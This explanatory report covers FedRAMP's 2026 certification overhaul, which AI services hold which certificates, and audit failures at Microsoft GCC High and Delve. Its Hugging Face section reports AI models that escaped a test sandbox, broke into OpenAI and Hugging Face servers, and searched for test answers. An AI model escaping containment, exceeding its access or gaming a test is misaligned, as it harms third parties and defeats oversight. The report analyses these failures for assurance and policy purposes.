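FedRAMP replaced the old impact levels with four classes, A to D, partly because a "Moderate" label on a cloud service could make it seem that FedRAMP had rated the impact of an agency's systems, which agencies have to do themselves. The Marketplace, FedRAMP's list of services, describes a class as reflecting documentation and ongoing reporting requirements, so an agency can't conclude that a Class C service suits every system it rates as moderate.

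The System Security Plan is also going. According to FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*, a provider's plans matter less than the outcomes of its decisions. Two main documents replace the plan:

- The Certification Package Overview describes the service and what the assessment covers.
- The Security Decision Record covers each control, indicator and FedRAMP rule. It contains the provider's explanation and evidence, and also replaces the assessor's old report.

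Together with the Secure Configuration Guide for customers, these make up most of the package. An out-of-date statement in the Security Decision Record counts as a vulnerability, which the provider must find and fix like any other. For example, a provider that changes its login system without updating the record has a vulnerability under FedRAMP's rules, even if the new system is better.

Providers also no longer keep plans for fixing known weaknesses. FedRAMP found that providers mostly used these plans to put off repairs. Providers now give their government customers a list of the weaknesses they have accepted, so each agency can decide whether to accept them too.

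The new rules take effect in stages. The dates below come from FedRAMP's *Important Dates for the Consolidated Rules for 2026* and its other notices.

| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 4 July 2026 | Providers can start to adopt the rules |
| 3 August 2026 | Applications open for 20x Class A |
| 31 August 2026 | Applications open for 20x Classes B and C |
| 7 December 2026 | The rules on finding and fixing vulnerabilities become mandatory |
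| 1 January 2027 | The remaining rules start to become mandatory, in most cases at a provider's next assessment |
| 7 March 2027 | The grace period for the vulnerability rules ends |
| 11 June 2027 | FedRAMP stops accepting new Rev5 applications |
| 31 December 2028 | The earliest date on which existing Rev5 certifications are due to end, unless FedRAMP receives other orders |

FedRAMP had planned to make the vulnerability rules mandatory in June 2027. It made the date earlier after CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, issued a directive in June 2026 on fixing the most dangerous flaws first. Most Rev5 providers still scanned for flaws once a month, which FedRAMP (2026) called insufficient. After 7 March, FedRAMP will revoke the certificates of providers that don't follow the new rules.

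On 1 December 2026, FedRAMP announced how it would start to close out the remaining Rev5 certifications. It also proposed ending Li-SaaS, a simplified version of Rev5 for low-risk software. A provider that has mapped its controls to Rev5 can reuse much of that work, because the indicators are mapped to SP 800-53. But it will have to replace many of its written descriptions with checks, which takes engineers as well as compliance staff.

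### From a SOC 2 report to Class A

Small cloud services rarely went through Rev5 because it cost too much. In January 2026, FedRAMP's *RFC-0022 Leveraging External Frameworks* gave the example of an agency that buys 500 licences at $10 a month:

500 × $10 × 12 = $60,000 a year

The profit on that sale would pay only a fraction of one security engineer's salary, and the agency might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars reviewing the service. FedRAMP therefore proposed a cheaper path for trial use, which became Class A. Under the proposal, FedRAMP would accept an existing assessment under any of six frameworks, including SOC 2 Type II and ISO/IEC 27001, and the provider would map that assessment to 13 Key Security Indicators.

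The final rule is narrower. At the end of October 2026, FedRAMP (2026) accepted SOC 2 Type II, its own Rev5 assessments and those of GovRAMP, a similar programme for state governments. It required seven indicators:

- logging changes
- restricting network traffic
- reviewing staff training
- automating account management
- adopting login methods without passwords
- reviewing the procedures for responding to incidents
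- securing information.

FedRAMP relaxed the requirements less than the cut from 13 to seven suggests. Four of the original 13 covered dealings with FedRAMP and agencies, such as keeping a contact address. Similar duties are now in separate rules that Class A providers must also follow, and those rules also require providers to search for vulnerabilities and to report every three months. FedRAMP announced further changes to Class A on 3 December, so applicants need to check the current list.

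Suppose a company that sells scheduling software wants to use its SOC 2 Type II report as evidence for the indicator that read, in September 2025, "Log and monitor service modifications". The company's auditor examined 25 software changes and found a log entry for each. This supports the claim that the company logs changes made through its normal process. It does not show that anyone monitors the log, or that the log would record a change an engineer made directly on a server.

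The company therefore has to add its own evidence. Under the January proposal, it would have had to state that no independent auditor had checked this evidence. Under the final rule, the company should provide a summary detailed enough that reviewers don't need to search the original report. FedRAMP notes that "see SOC 2 report" is not particularly helpful.

A company can choose whether to hire a FedRAMP-recognised assessor to check its Class A package. If it doesn't, only FedRAMP's reviewers look at how its controls map to the indicators, although the SOC 2 auditor has tested the controls themselves. Later independent assessments also follow the original framework's requirements, so the company continues its SOC 2 audits.

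FedRAMP's *Initial Outcome from RFC-0022 Leveraging External Frameworks* (2026) acknowledges public concerns about the quality and reliability of SOC 2 Type II audits. FedRAMP started with these audits because agencies already used them most often for trials. It grants no reciprocity, so a SOC 2 report does not count as a FedRAMP assessment in any higher class. A provider has two years from its first listing to schedule an assessment for Class B, C or D.

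*Files.com FedRAMP Certified*, a company announcement, describes how a file-sharing service used this path, building its Class A certification on the SOC 2 Type II audits it had undergone for years. There were only seven Class A certifications by early November. Nobody in the first pilot had been interested in reusing assessments such as SOC 2, but those companies were applying for a fuller authorization. Class A is more attractive to a company that wants a first government customer before it pays for a new assessment.

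### Which AI services have which certificate

In August 2025, FedRAMP published criteria for prioritizing AI services, giving them a faster way into the programme. It added ChatGPT to its priority list on 2 September, and Perplexity became the second AI platform on the list that November (Nazzaro, 2025, *Perplexity becomes second AI platform cleared for FedRAMP prioritization*). At the same time, Perplexity agreed to sell its product to agencies for 25 cents each over 18 months, according to FedScoop.

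Priority status gets a company reviewed sooner, but it is not a finding about security. It let AI companies enter the second pilot when most others could not. ChatGPT had its pilot certificate by July 2026.

The table shows where four AI companies stood in early November 2026, when Will reported on the first full Class C certification.

| Service | Status under 20x |
|---|---|
| Perplexity Enterprise and API Platform | Full Class C |
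| OpenAI's ChatGPT | Pilot Class C |
| Google's Gemini for Government | Pilot Class B |
| Anthropic's own product | Application process begun |

Perplexity had also started in a lower class. FedRAMP's *Perplexity Enterprise and API Platform* once listed the product in Class B, with a certification date of 1 February 2026. Perplexity's Class C certificate was the first to follow the 2026 rules in full. No service yet had a full Class B certificate, and none had a 20x certificate in Class D, for which FedRAMP was still preparing a pilot.

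A pilot certificate is valid, and agencies can use the service. But the provider was assessed against the pilot's requirements, which changed as FedRAMP learned from the pilot, and it must now meet the final rules. In July, FedRAMP (2026) removed the 12-month limit on pilot certificates. Holders must instead show progress at quarterly meetings and meet the same deadlines as other providers, or lose the certificate. Since 21 October, the Marketplace has labelled pilot certificates, which makes it easier to tell ChatGPT's Class C certificate from Perplexity's.

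Perplexity completed the newer set of requirements first, but that difference is not evidence that it is more secure than ChatGPT. To compare the two, an agency would need to read both Security Decision Records, including the values each company chose for itself.

**Models in other companies' clouds.** An agency can use Claude through Amazon's Bedrock before Anthropic has its own certificate. It then relies on Amazon's certification, which must cover both Bedrock and the version of Claude the agency uses. The same applies to OpenAI's models on Microsoft's Azure and to models on Google's Vertex AI. In each case, the cloud provider operates the service and the agency inherits its controls. Anthropic's certificate, when it comes, will cover only the service that Anthropic operates.

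An application can also combine several such services. Perplexity could rely on Amazon's assessed controls if it reached Claude through a certified part of Bedrock, but if it sent questions to an uncertified service, it would have to explain how that could affect federal data. Since 2 November, Marketplace pages have had a tab that lists the outside services a product uses, how it uses them, and whether they have FedRAMP certificates, so an agency can check there before asking Perplexity where it sends questions.

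Since 10 November, the Marketplace has also shown a description of each certified service within a product and the date it became available. This helps with large clouds, where one certificate can cover dozens of services but leave out the newest.

### How a new model enters a certified service

Under the old rules, a provider had to request approval for a significant change. The 2026 rules sort changes into categories and replace these requests with notification requirements. Providers must also summarise changes FedRAMP calls "transformative" in their quarterly reports to agencies, and keep their package up to date.

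A new model could be a small or a large change. If OpenAI replaces a GPT model with a slightly better one on the same machines, customer data takes the same path and the same people have access to it. If the new model can also open web pages and send emails, it can move data to places the old one could not. The provider is the first to judge the size of the change, and has an interest in calling it small. An agency that cares about the difference should ask for its agreement with the provider to require notice of every new model.

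This arrangement suits ordinary software, which providers update many times a day. Requiring approval for every change would leave agencies using old versions, including some with known flaws. The arrangement also applies to AI models such as GPT-5.6, so agencies may start using a new model before anyone at FedRAMP has examined it.

The automated checks continue to run after such a change, but they would probably all return the same results as before, because the new model does not alter who can log in, which connections the firewall allows or whether the provider encrypts its storage. A daily result of "true" is therefore almost no evidence about the model, though it is good evidence that the service around it still works as it did.

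None of the 48 items in the first draft tests how a model behaves. Neither do the eight indicators that FedRAMP proposed to add in September 2025, nor the seven it required for Class A. Some could apply to a model indirectly:

- One indicator requires automated tests of changes. A provider could include a test of whether a new model refuses dangerous requests, but it could also test only whether the software still runs.
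- Another requires cryptographic checks of integrity. These could show that someone had altered the file of weights.
- A third group concerns suppliers, and could lead an application maker to ask a model developer for its test results.

The rules on vulnerabilities may reach further, because FedRAMP requires providers to look for all weaknesses in their service, not only known software flaws. If a prompt injection can make a government chatbot reveal an agency's files, that seems to be such a weakness. The provider would have to find it, then rate and reduce the possible harm to agencies.

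That duty is still limited roughly to incidents that endanger customer data. If a chatbot leaks an agency's files, the provider must report it because the leak affects the confidentiality of federal data. Many people would consider it worse if the same chatbot gave a staff member instructions for making a poison, but FedRAMP's incident rules would not require a report because no federal data would have leaked or changed.

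FedRAMP could add an indicator such as "Test each new model for prompt injection before release". An assessor could check that the provider ran the tests and set a limit for failures. Choosing the limit would be harder. A login method either resists phishing or doesn't, but a model that resists 98% of attacks may fail against the next one, and the right limit depends on what the model can access. A chatbot that can't read files can safely fail more often than an agent that reads an agency's email.

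### What the contact test measures

In late 2025, FedRAMP found that its messages about an emergency CISA directive had failed to reach providers because of badly kept inboxes and ticketing systems. So that it could warn providers about attacks, it then required each one to maintain a working address for security messages and began testing these addresses every quarter. FedRAMP's *Testing Readiness* (2026) describes the first test, which went to 635 services on 9 March.

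The July test was the first in which a provider could lose its certificate for failing. FedRAMP reported that 652 services (98.5%) responded and ten failed. Seven of the ten were in Class C. They included products from Accenture Federal Services and the security company Forcepoint, and a security robot from Knightscope. FedRAMP had also asked the agencies that used these products to help reach their makers. Some other providers responded late, and FedRAMP told agencies about them without naming them publicly.

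A provider passed by receiving an email, opening a form and filling it in within a week. The requirement is modest but useful, because a provider that fails it probably won't react to a real warning either. The most common mistake was an inbox that rejected mail from outside the company. The test doesn't measure whether the person who answers can fix a flaw or how long the repair would take, so a company with poor security would pass if its compliance officer was attentive.

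The July form also asked providers to confirm that they would adopt the new vulnerability rules by 7 December. A provider could confirm this without having made much progress. FedRAMP seems to have recognised this. It announced in November that its next test would collect information on each provider's progress, and it started that test on 3 December, four days before the deadline (FedRAMP, 2026). Providers will still report their own progress, so agencies will have to wait for later assessments to learn whether the reports are true.

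## What certificates missed: three cases from 2026

A certificate can mislead readers because the provider's evidence is poor, the auditor tests too little, someone certifies the service despite known problems, or the problem is outside the certificate's scope. Three cases that became public in 2026 involved different combinations of these causes. The first concerns Microsoft's office software, and the second concerns a company that helps others prepare for SOC 2 audits. Only the third involves AI models.

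### Microsoft's government cloud

GCC High is a version of Microsoft's Office 365 for US agencies and defence contractors that handle sensitive data. FedRAMP authorised it on 26 December 2024. In March 2026 ProPublica reported that FedRAMP's reviewers had never learned how most of the service protected its data. ProPublica based its report on internal documents and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors.

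At that time, an agency could approve a service and start using it before FedRAMP finished its own review. An assessor paid by Microsoft examined GCC High. The Justice Department also evaluated the service and approved it in early 2020. FedRAMP began its review that April.

The reviewers asked for a data flow diagram for each part of the service, showing the path data takes between servers and where software encrypts and decrypts it. Microsoft called the request too challenging, so the reviewers suggested starting with email alone. Months later Microsoft sent a paper on its encryption strategy that left out where encryption began and ended. The reviewers then supplied a template, but Microsoft's diagrams still lacked the detail they wanted. Members of the review team told ProPublica that Amazon and Google routinely provided that detail.

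The missing detail matters because a strategy paper can be accurate even when one connection is unprotected. Suppose an email passes through five servers, and the third decrypts it to scan for viruses, then forwards it unencrypted. The strategy paper would read the same whether or not the third server re-encrypted the email, but a diagram would show an assessor which connection to test.

By October 2023 FedRAMP's staff had spent 480 hours on the review and held 18 technical sessions with Microsoft. That averages about three hours a week over three years, so waiting probably accounted for much of the delay. FedRAMP's interim director ended the review and told Microsoft to start again if it still wanted authorisation. Microsoft objected, and at a meeting that December the Justice Department's chief information officer took its side.

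A new director, Pete Waterman, restarted the review in the summer of 2024. His team set the diagrams aside and looked at other evidence. It finished reviewing two of the many services, Exchange Online and Teams, and found fundamental problems with how Microsoft scanned for flaws and how quickly it fixed them. The team reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture".

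FedRAMP approved GCC High anyway, largely because refusing would have affected the agencies that already used it. FedRAMP attached conditions and a cover report warning agencies of unknown risks.

Microsoft says it provided "comprehensive documentation" and FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams. It also says FedRAMP never passed on the last team's criticisms, and that Microsoft has since met the conditions. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs FedRAMP, did not answer questions about GCC High. It said the program had made significant reforms and that its role is to ensure agencies have enough information to judge the risks themselves. That description of its role is a poor defence of this approval, because the reviewers mainly complained that they lacked enough information. An agency with a smaller security team was unlikely to get more information from Microsoft than FedRAMP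 had.

The assessors' role is disputed. A former reviewer told ProPublica that Coalfire and Kratos, the two firms Microsoft hired in turn, privately admitted in 2020 that they could hardly get the information they needed. Kratos stands by its official recommendation and denies that it would approve a product it could not fully examine. FedRAMP put Kratos on a corrective action plan, which Kratos disagreed with. If the reviewer is right, the assessors were more candid with the government in private than in the report Microsoft paid for.

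The clearest failure was FedRAMP's decision to certify the service when it knew what evidence had been missing from the start. Refusing would have been much easier in 2020, when the Justice Department was only starting to use the service, than in 2024, when other agencies and weapons manufacturers depended on it.

None of this shows that the encryption was weak, and ProPublica does not report that anyone broke into GCC High through the undocumented parts. But the security plan that Microsoft gave the Justice Department did not mention that engineers based in China helped maintain the service. The department barred non-citizens from such work without a waiver. Microsoft says it told Justice officials about the engineers before 2020, and it has since ended the practice. An assessor who only compares a service with its plan can easily miss what the plan omits.

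### The Delve allegations

Delve, an American start-up, sells software that helps companies prepare for SOC 2 and other audits. In March 2026 an anonymous group of customers accused it of selling fake compliance. *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026) drew on the group's own experience and a leaked spreadsheet of clients' audit reports. Of 494 leaked reports, 493 were nearly identical and shared a typing error, according to WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*.

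The most serious allegation is that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions before the auditors had examined anything. According to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), some conclusions allegedly predated the end of the period they covered, and some reports listed controls as effective although evidence of access reviews or logging was missing.

DeepDelver also describes what the author's employer saw as a Delve customer. The software offered ready-made minutes of board meetings that had never taken place, along with three ready-made security incidents and ten standard risks, and the customer only had to click "accept". A public page listing the employer's security measures was available before it had done any work. The page listed a penetration test, in which specialists try to break in, and a data recovery exercise, but the employer had done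 neither. The employer was partly to blame, because it adopted Delve's policies knowing that they were inaccurate.

The price was another warning sign. Delve allegedly cut its offer from $15,000 to $6,000 and added ISO/IEC 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test. Even if the whole $6,000 had gone to the testers, they would have earned $30 an hour.

Delve denies the allegations. In its *Response to Misleading Claims*, it says that it does not issue reports, that independent licensed auditors test the controls, and that customers may choose their own auditor. It describes the minutes and policies as templates for customers to correct, and argues that similar reports are to be expected when many companies adopt the same controls. DeepDelver says two audit firms handled nearly all of Delve's recent clients. One of them, Accorp, has denied any affiliation with Delve, according to the consultancy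 Development Corporate.

Delve is right that shared wording proves little. Two companies with the same control on departing staff may well describe it identically. They are much less likely to have had the same number of departures and the same failures, so the test results are better evidence than the descriptions. DeepDelver writes that Delve told customers that auditors had never flagged a single issue with its process. Suppose this meant that none of the 494 reports listed an exception, and that honest audits find one in only 1% of companies. The chance of 494 clean reports would be:

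0.99⁴⁹⁴ ≈ 0.007

At 5%, it would be about one in 100 billion. The calculation assumes that the audits were independent of one another. Nobody has established that all the reports were clean, though anyone with the full set could check by counting the exceptions.

Delve itself says that customers get a draft report to edit before the auditors test the controls. This is harmless if the draft contains only the customer's description of its own systems, which the customer has to write anyway. If the draft already contains test results, the auditor is signing someone else's conclusions. Delve's response doesn't specify what the drafts contain.

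According to WeMoral, Y Combinator, which had backed Delve, cut ties with it, and a class action followed. No court or regulator appears to have published a finding on the allegations. Delve later repeated that it had "never signed an audit report", according to Infinity Compliance (2026). Some of the coverage, such as Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal*, comes from other sellers of compliance services, which may gain from Delve's troubles.

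The accounting profession has responded to the general problem but has not ruled on Delve. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* reports that the American Institute of CPAs has been watching firms that produce many SOC 2 reports with outside software. Carl Mayes, the institute's vice president for ethics and firm quality, said some firms were "leaning too heavily" on such platforms and not applying the judgement the institute's standards require. The institute has issued guidance on this to peer reviewers, the accountants who check other firms' work.

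An audit firm has a peer review every three years, according to AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025). A reviewer who reads only one copied report may not notice the copying, because it shows only when someone compares several reports. Customers have the same difficulty, since each usually sees one report per supplier. Peer reviewers could run a text comparison on all of a firm's recent reports in minutes. The AICPA has also proposed changes to the SOC 2 criteria, according to the *Journal of Accountancy*, but better criteria won't help if auditors don't test against them.

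If the allegations are true, both the evidence and the auditors failed. Even if Delve's account is true, the auditors are answerable for every opinion they signed, and it is still unclear what they tested. No separate body reviews a SOC 2 opinion before customers rely on it. Many buyers don't look further either. Corporate Compliance Insights describes how procurement teams stop asking questions once they see the auditor's signature. FedRAMP accepts SOC 2 reports for its entry class, but it reads the package itself and has acknowledged doubts about these audits.

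### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems. It had loosened their usual safeguards to measure their full ability, and ran the tests in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The models escaped that environment and broke into parts of OpenAI's research network, then into Hugging Face, where they looked for answers to the test.

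OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that an unreleased research model did most of this, but GPT-5.6 Sol took part and copied some private test data to a public page. The models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Inside OpenAI, they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials.

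Federal customers got GPT-5.6 on 10 July, just as the intrusion into Hugging Face was beginning. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing its source, and OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July. So nobody outside OpenAI could have considered the breach when the models first entered the government service. That was no longer true by late July, when staff at the Department of Health and Human Services got access, as Nextgov/FCW reported. In September the GSA offered federal, state and local governments ChatGPT models at half price.

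The certificate covers ChatGPT Enterprise and the API Platform, and the breach took place in research systems. OpenAI says the breach did not affect customer data or how its products work, which would put it outside the certificate's scope. But FedRAMP's scope depends on what could affect federal data, regardless of which team owns the machine, and the research network could have affected that data in two ways.

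The stored secrets are one possible route into the government service. If any of the 956 secrets opened a system in that service, the place where OpenAI kept them belonged in the certification's scope. Some were credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. If that tool also monitors the government service, an intruder might have been able to weaken the monitoring. An assessor could settle this by comparing the list of secrets with the list of certified systems.

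The other is through the models, which start out in research. Someone who altered a model's weights there could change the answers an agency later received. There is no public sign that this happened. An assessor could check whether OpenAI compares hashes of the weights when it moves a model into the government service.

The certificate's scope is therefore the best explanation of why it gave no warning. The assessor of a chatbot service had no obvious reason to examine a hacking test on a research network. OpenAI was at fault for not isolating the models adequately or following up properly on earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams had noticed forbidden internet access, but the people who led the response to a related incident on 5 July did not know how much that access mattered, and the tests resumed.

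A wider scope might not have been enough, because an assessor who tried to connect directly from a test machine to the internet might have found the connection blocked and recorded a pass. The incident records would have been more useful, because an assessor who read them in June could have asked what happened to the report from May.

FedRAMP chief Waterman spoke about the Hugging Face breach at a conference on 23 July. He said, "I don't want you in the federal marketplace," about companies that say they lack the resources to fix a dangerous, exposed flaw within days (Nextgov/FCW, *After Hugging Face breach, FedRAMP chief tells slow-to-patch vendors to stay out*, 2026). He announced no enforcement against OpenAI or any other company.

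Quick repairs would have solved only part of the problem, because some of the flaws the models exploited were previously unknown and had no patch. FedRAMP also requires 20x providers to verify the state of their machines at least once every three days. Hugging Face said the models carried out thousands of actions over a weekend, so an attack of that length could begin and end between two checks.

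OpenAI's certification assessor doesn't appear to have commented publicly. The security company CrowdStrike helped OpenAI validate its findings, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published their own investigation of the models' behaviour. These investigations began after the damage and covered different questions from a FedRAMP assessment.

Anthropic and Meta have since said that their models, like OpenAI's, hacked real systems during tests before release, according to Axios. A customer who wants assurance about such tests has to ask whether any audit covers the developer's testing environment, because a certificate for the finished product may not cover it.

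### Do certified companies have better security?

These cases became news because something had gone wrong, so they can't be used to estimate how often audits fail. FedRAMP listed more than 650 services in July 2026, and one bad approval is little evidence about the others. To learn how well audits work, researchers need to plant faults and count how many the auditors find, or compare breaches at certified companies with breaches at similar uncertified ones.

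In the payment card industry, shops can need a clean scan from an approved company. For *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (2019), Rahaman, Wang and Yao built a test shop with 35 faults they could switch on and off, and had six approved scanning services examine it. None of the six fully followed the industry's scanning rules, and services certified the shop while it still had major flaws. The researchers then ran a light scan of 1,203 real shopping sites and found that 86% had at least one violation that should have disqualified them. These automated scans are cheaper and shallower than a SOC 2 or FedRAMP assessment, so a human assessor might do better.

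A certificate can attract untrustworthy companies. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2011), Benjamin Edelman used independent safety ratings to compare websites that had a privacy seal from the company TRUSTe with websites that didn't. Sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy. Edelman argues that the seal was easy to get and most valuable to sites that visitors had reason to doubt. The effect should be weaker where a certificate is expensive and the auditor checks carefully, which is one reason the Delve allegations matter to honest companies with SOC 2 reports.

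Evidence on breaches is more limited. HITRUST reported that 0.59% of the environments it certified had a breach in 2024. This is encouraging, but HITRUST sells the certificates, relies on companies to report their breaches, and has no matched group of uncertified companies for comparison. Companies that pay for a demanding certificate probably had better security to begin with.

A fair comparison would also have to be large, because serious breaches are rare. Suppose 1% of uncertified companies have one each year and certification halves the risk. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a one-year study would need this many companies in each group:

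7.84 × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.005 × 0.995) ÷ 0.005² ≈ 4,700

The 7.84 comes from those two percentages. Only a few AI services had a FedRAMP 20x certificate in late 2026, so it will be years before anyone can run such a study on them.

The auditors are easier to study. In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Rubbinaccio (2026), who works for the compliance software company Secureframe, went through 24,041 peer review records and identified 261 firms that perform SOC 2 audits. Such records show how other accountants rated a firm's work. Finding out whether the firm's clients were secure would require matching the records with data on breaches.

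Results from ordinary IT should carry over to the ordinary parts of an AI service, such as logins, servers and software updates. An assessor who misses an unpatched server in a web shop will probably miss one behind a chatbot. The results carry over less well to the model. The faults in the card industry test had known signatures and a right answer, so a competent scanner could in principle have found them all. Nobody has a complete list of the ways to trick a language model, and assessors have much less practice at looking for them, so they seem likely to miss more.

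Researchers could also use planted faults to test assessments of AI services, and they wouldn't need thousands of companies to do it. They could build a chatbot service with, say, 20 known faults, including an altered weights file, a disabled filter and a test environment with a route to the internet. If ten assessors examined it independently, the results would show which faults most of them miss. No one appears to have published such an experiment.

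### What audits still achieve

Audits make companies do basic things they would otherwise put off. This seems true even in the Delve case. By DeepDelver's own account, each employee spent about two hours on a background check, security training and laptop settings. DeepDelver regarded this as tedious manual work, but it probably made some laptops more secure.

They also create records that others can use later. FedRAMP's reviewers failed to get the diagrams for GCC High, but their review left minutes, emails and a cover report. An agency that reads the cover report knows that there are unknown risks. According to the minutes, the reviewers found a problem each time they could see inside a part of the system. Without any review, the Justice Department's approval would have been the final assessment.

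Specific requirements also make it easier to prosecute false claims about security. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced the indictment of a former Accenture employee. Prosecutors allege that she misled agencies about how secure Accenture's cloud platform was and whether it met FedRAMP's requirements, hid defects from the assessors, and told colleagues to conceal the system's true state during demonstrations. She has pleaded not guilty. Accenture, which was not charged, says it reported the matter to the government itself. FedRAMP's requirements gave prosecutors specific statements to compare with the facts. A provider that gives reviewers a vague paper on its encryption strategy is much harder to prosecute, because the paper may contain nothing false.
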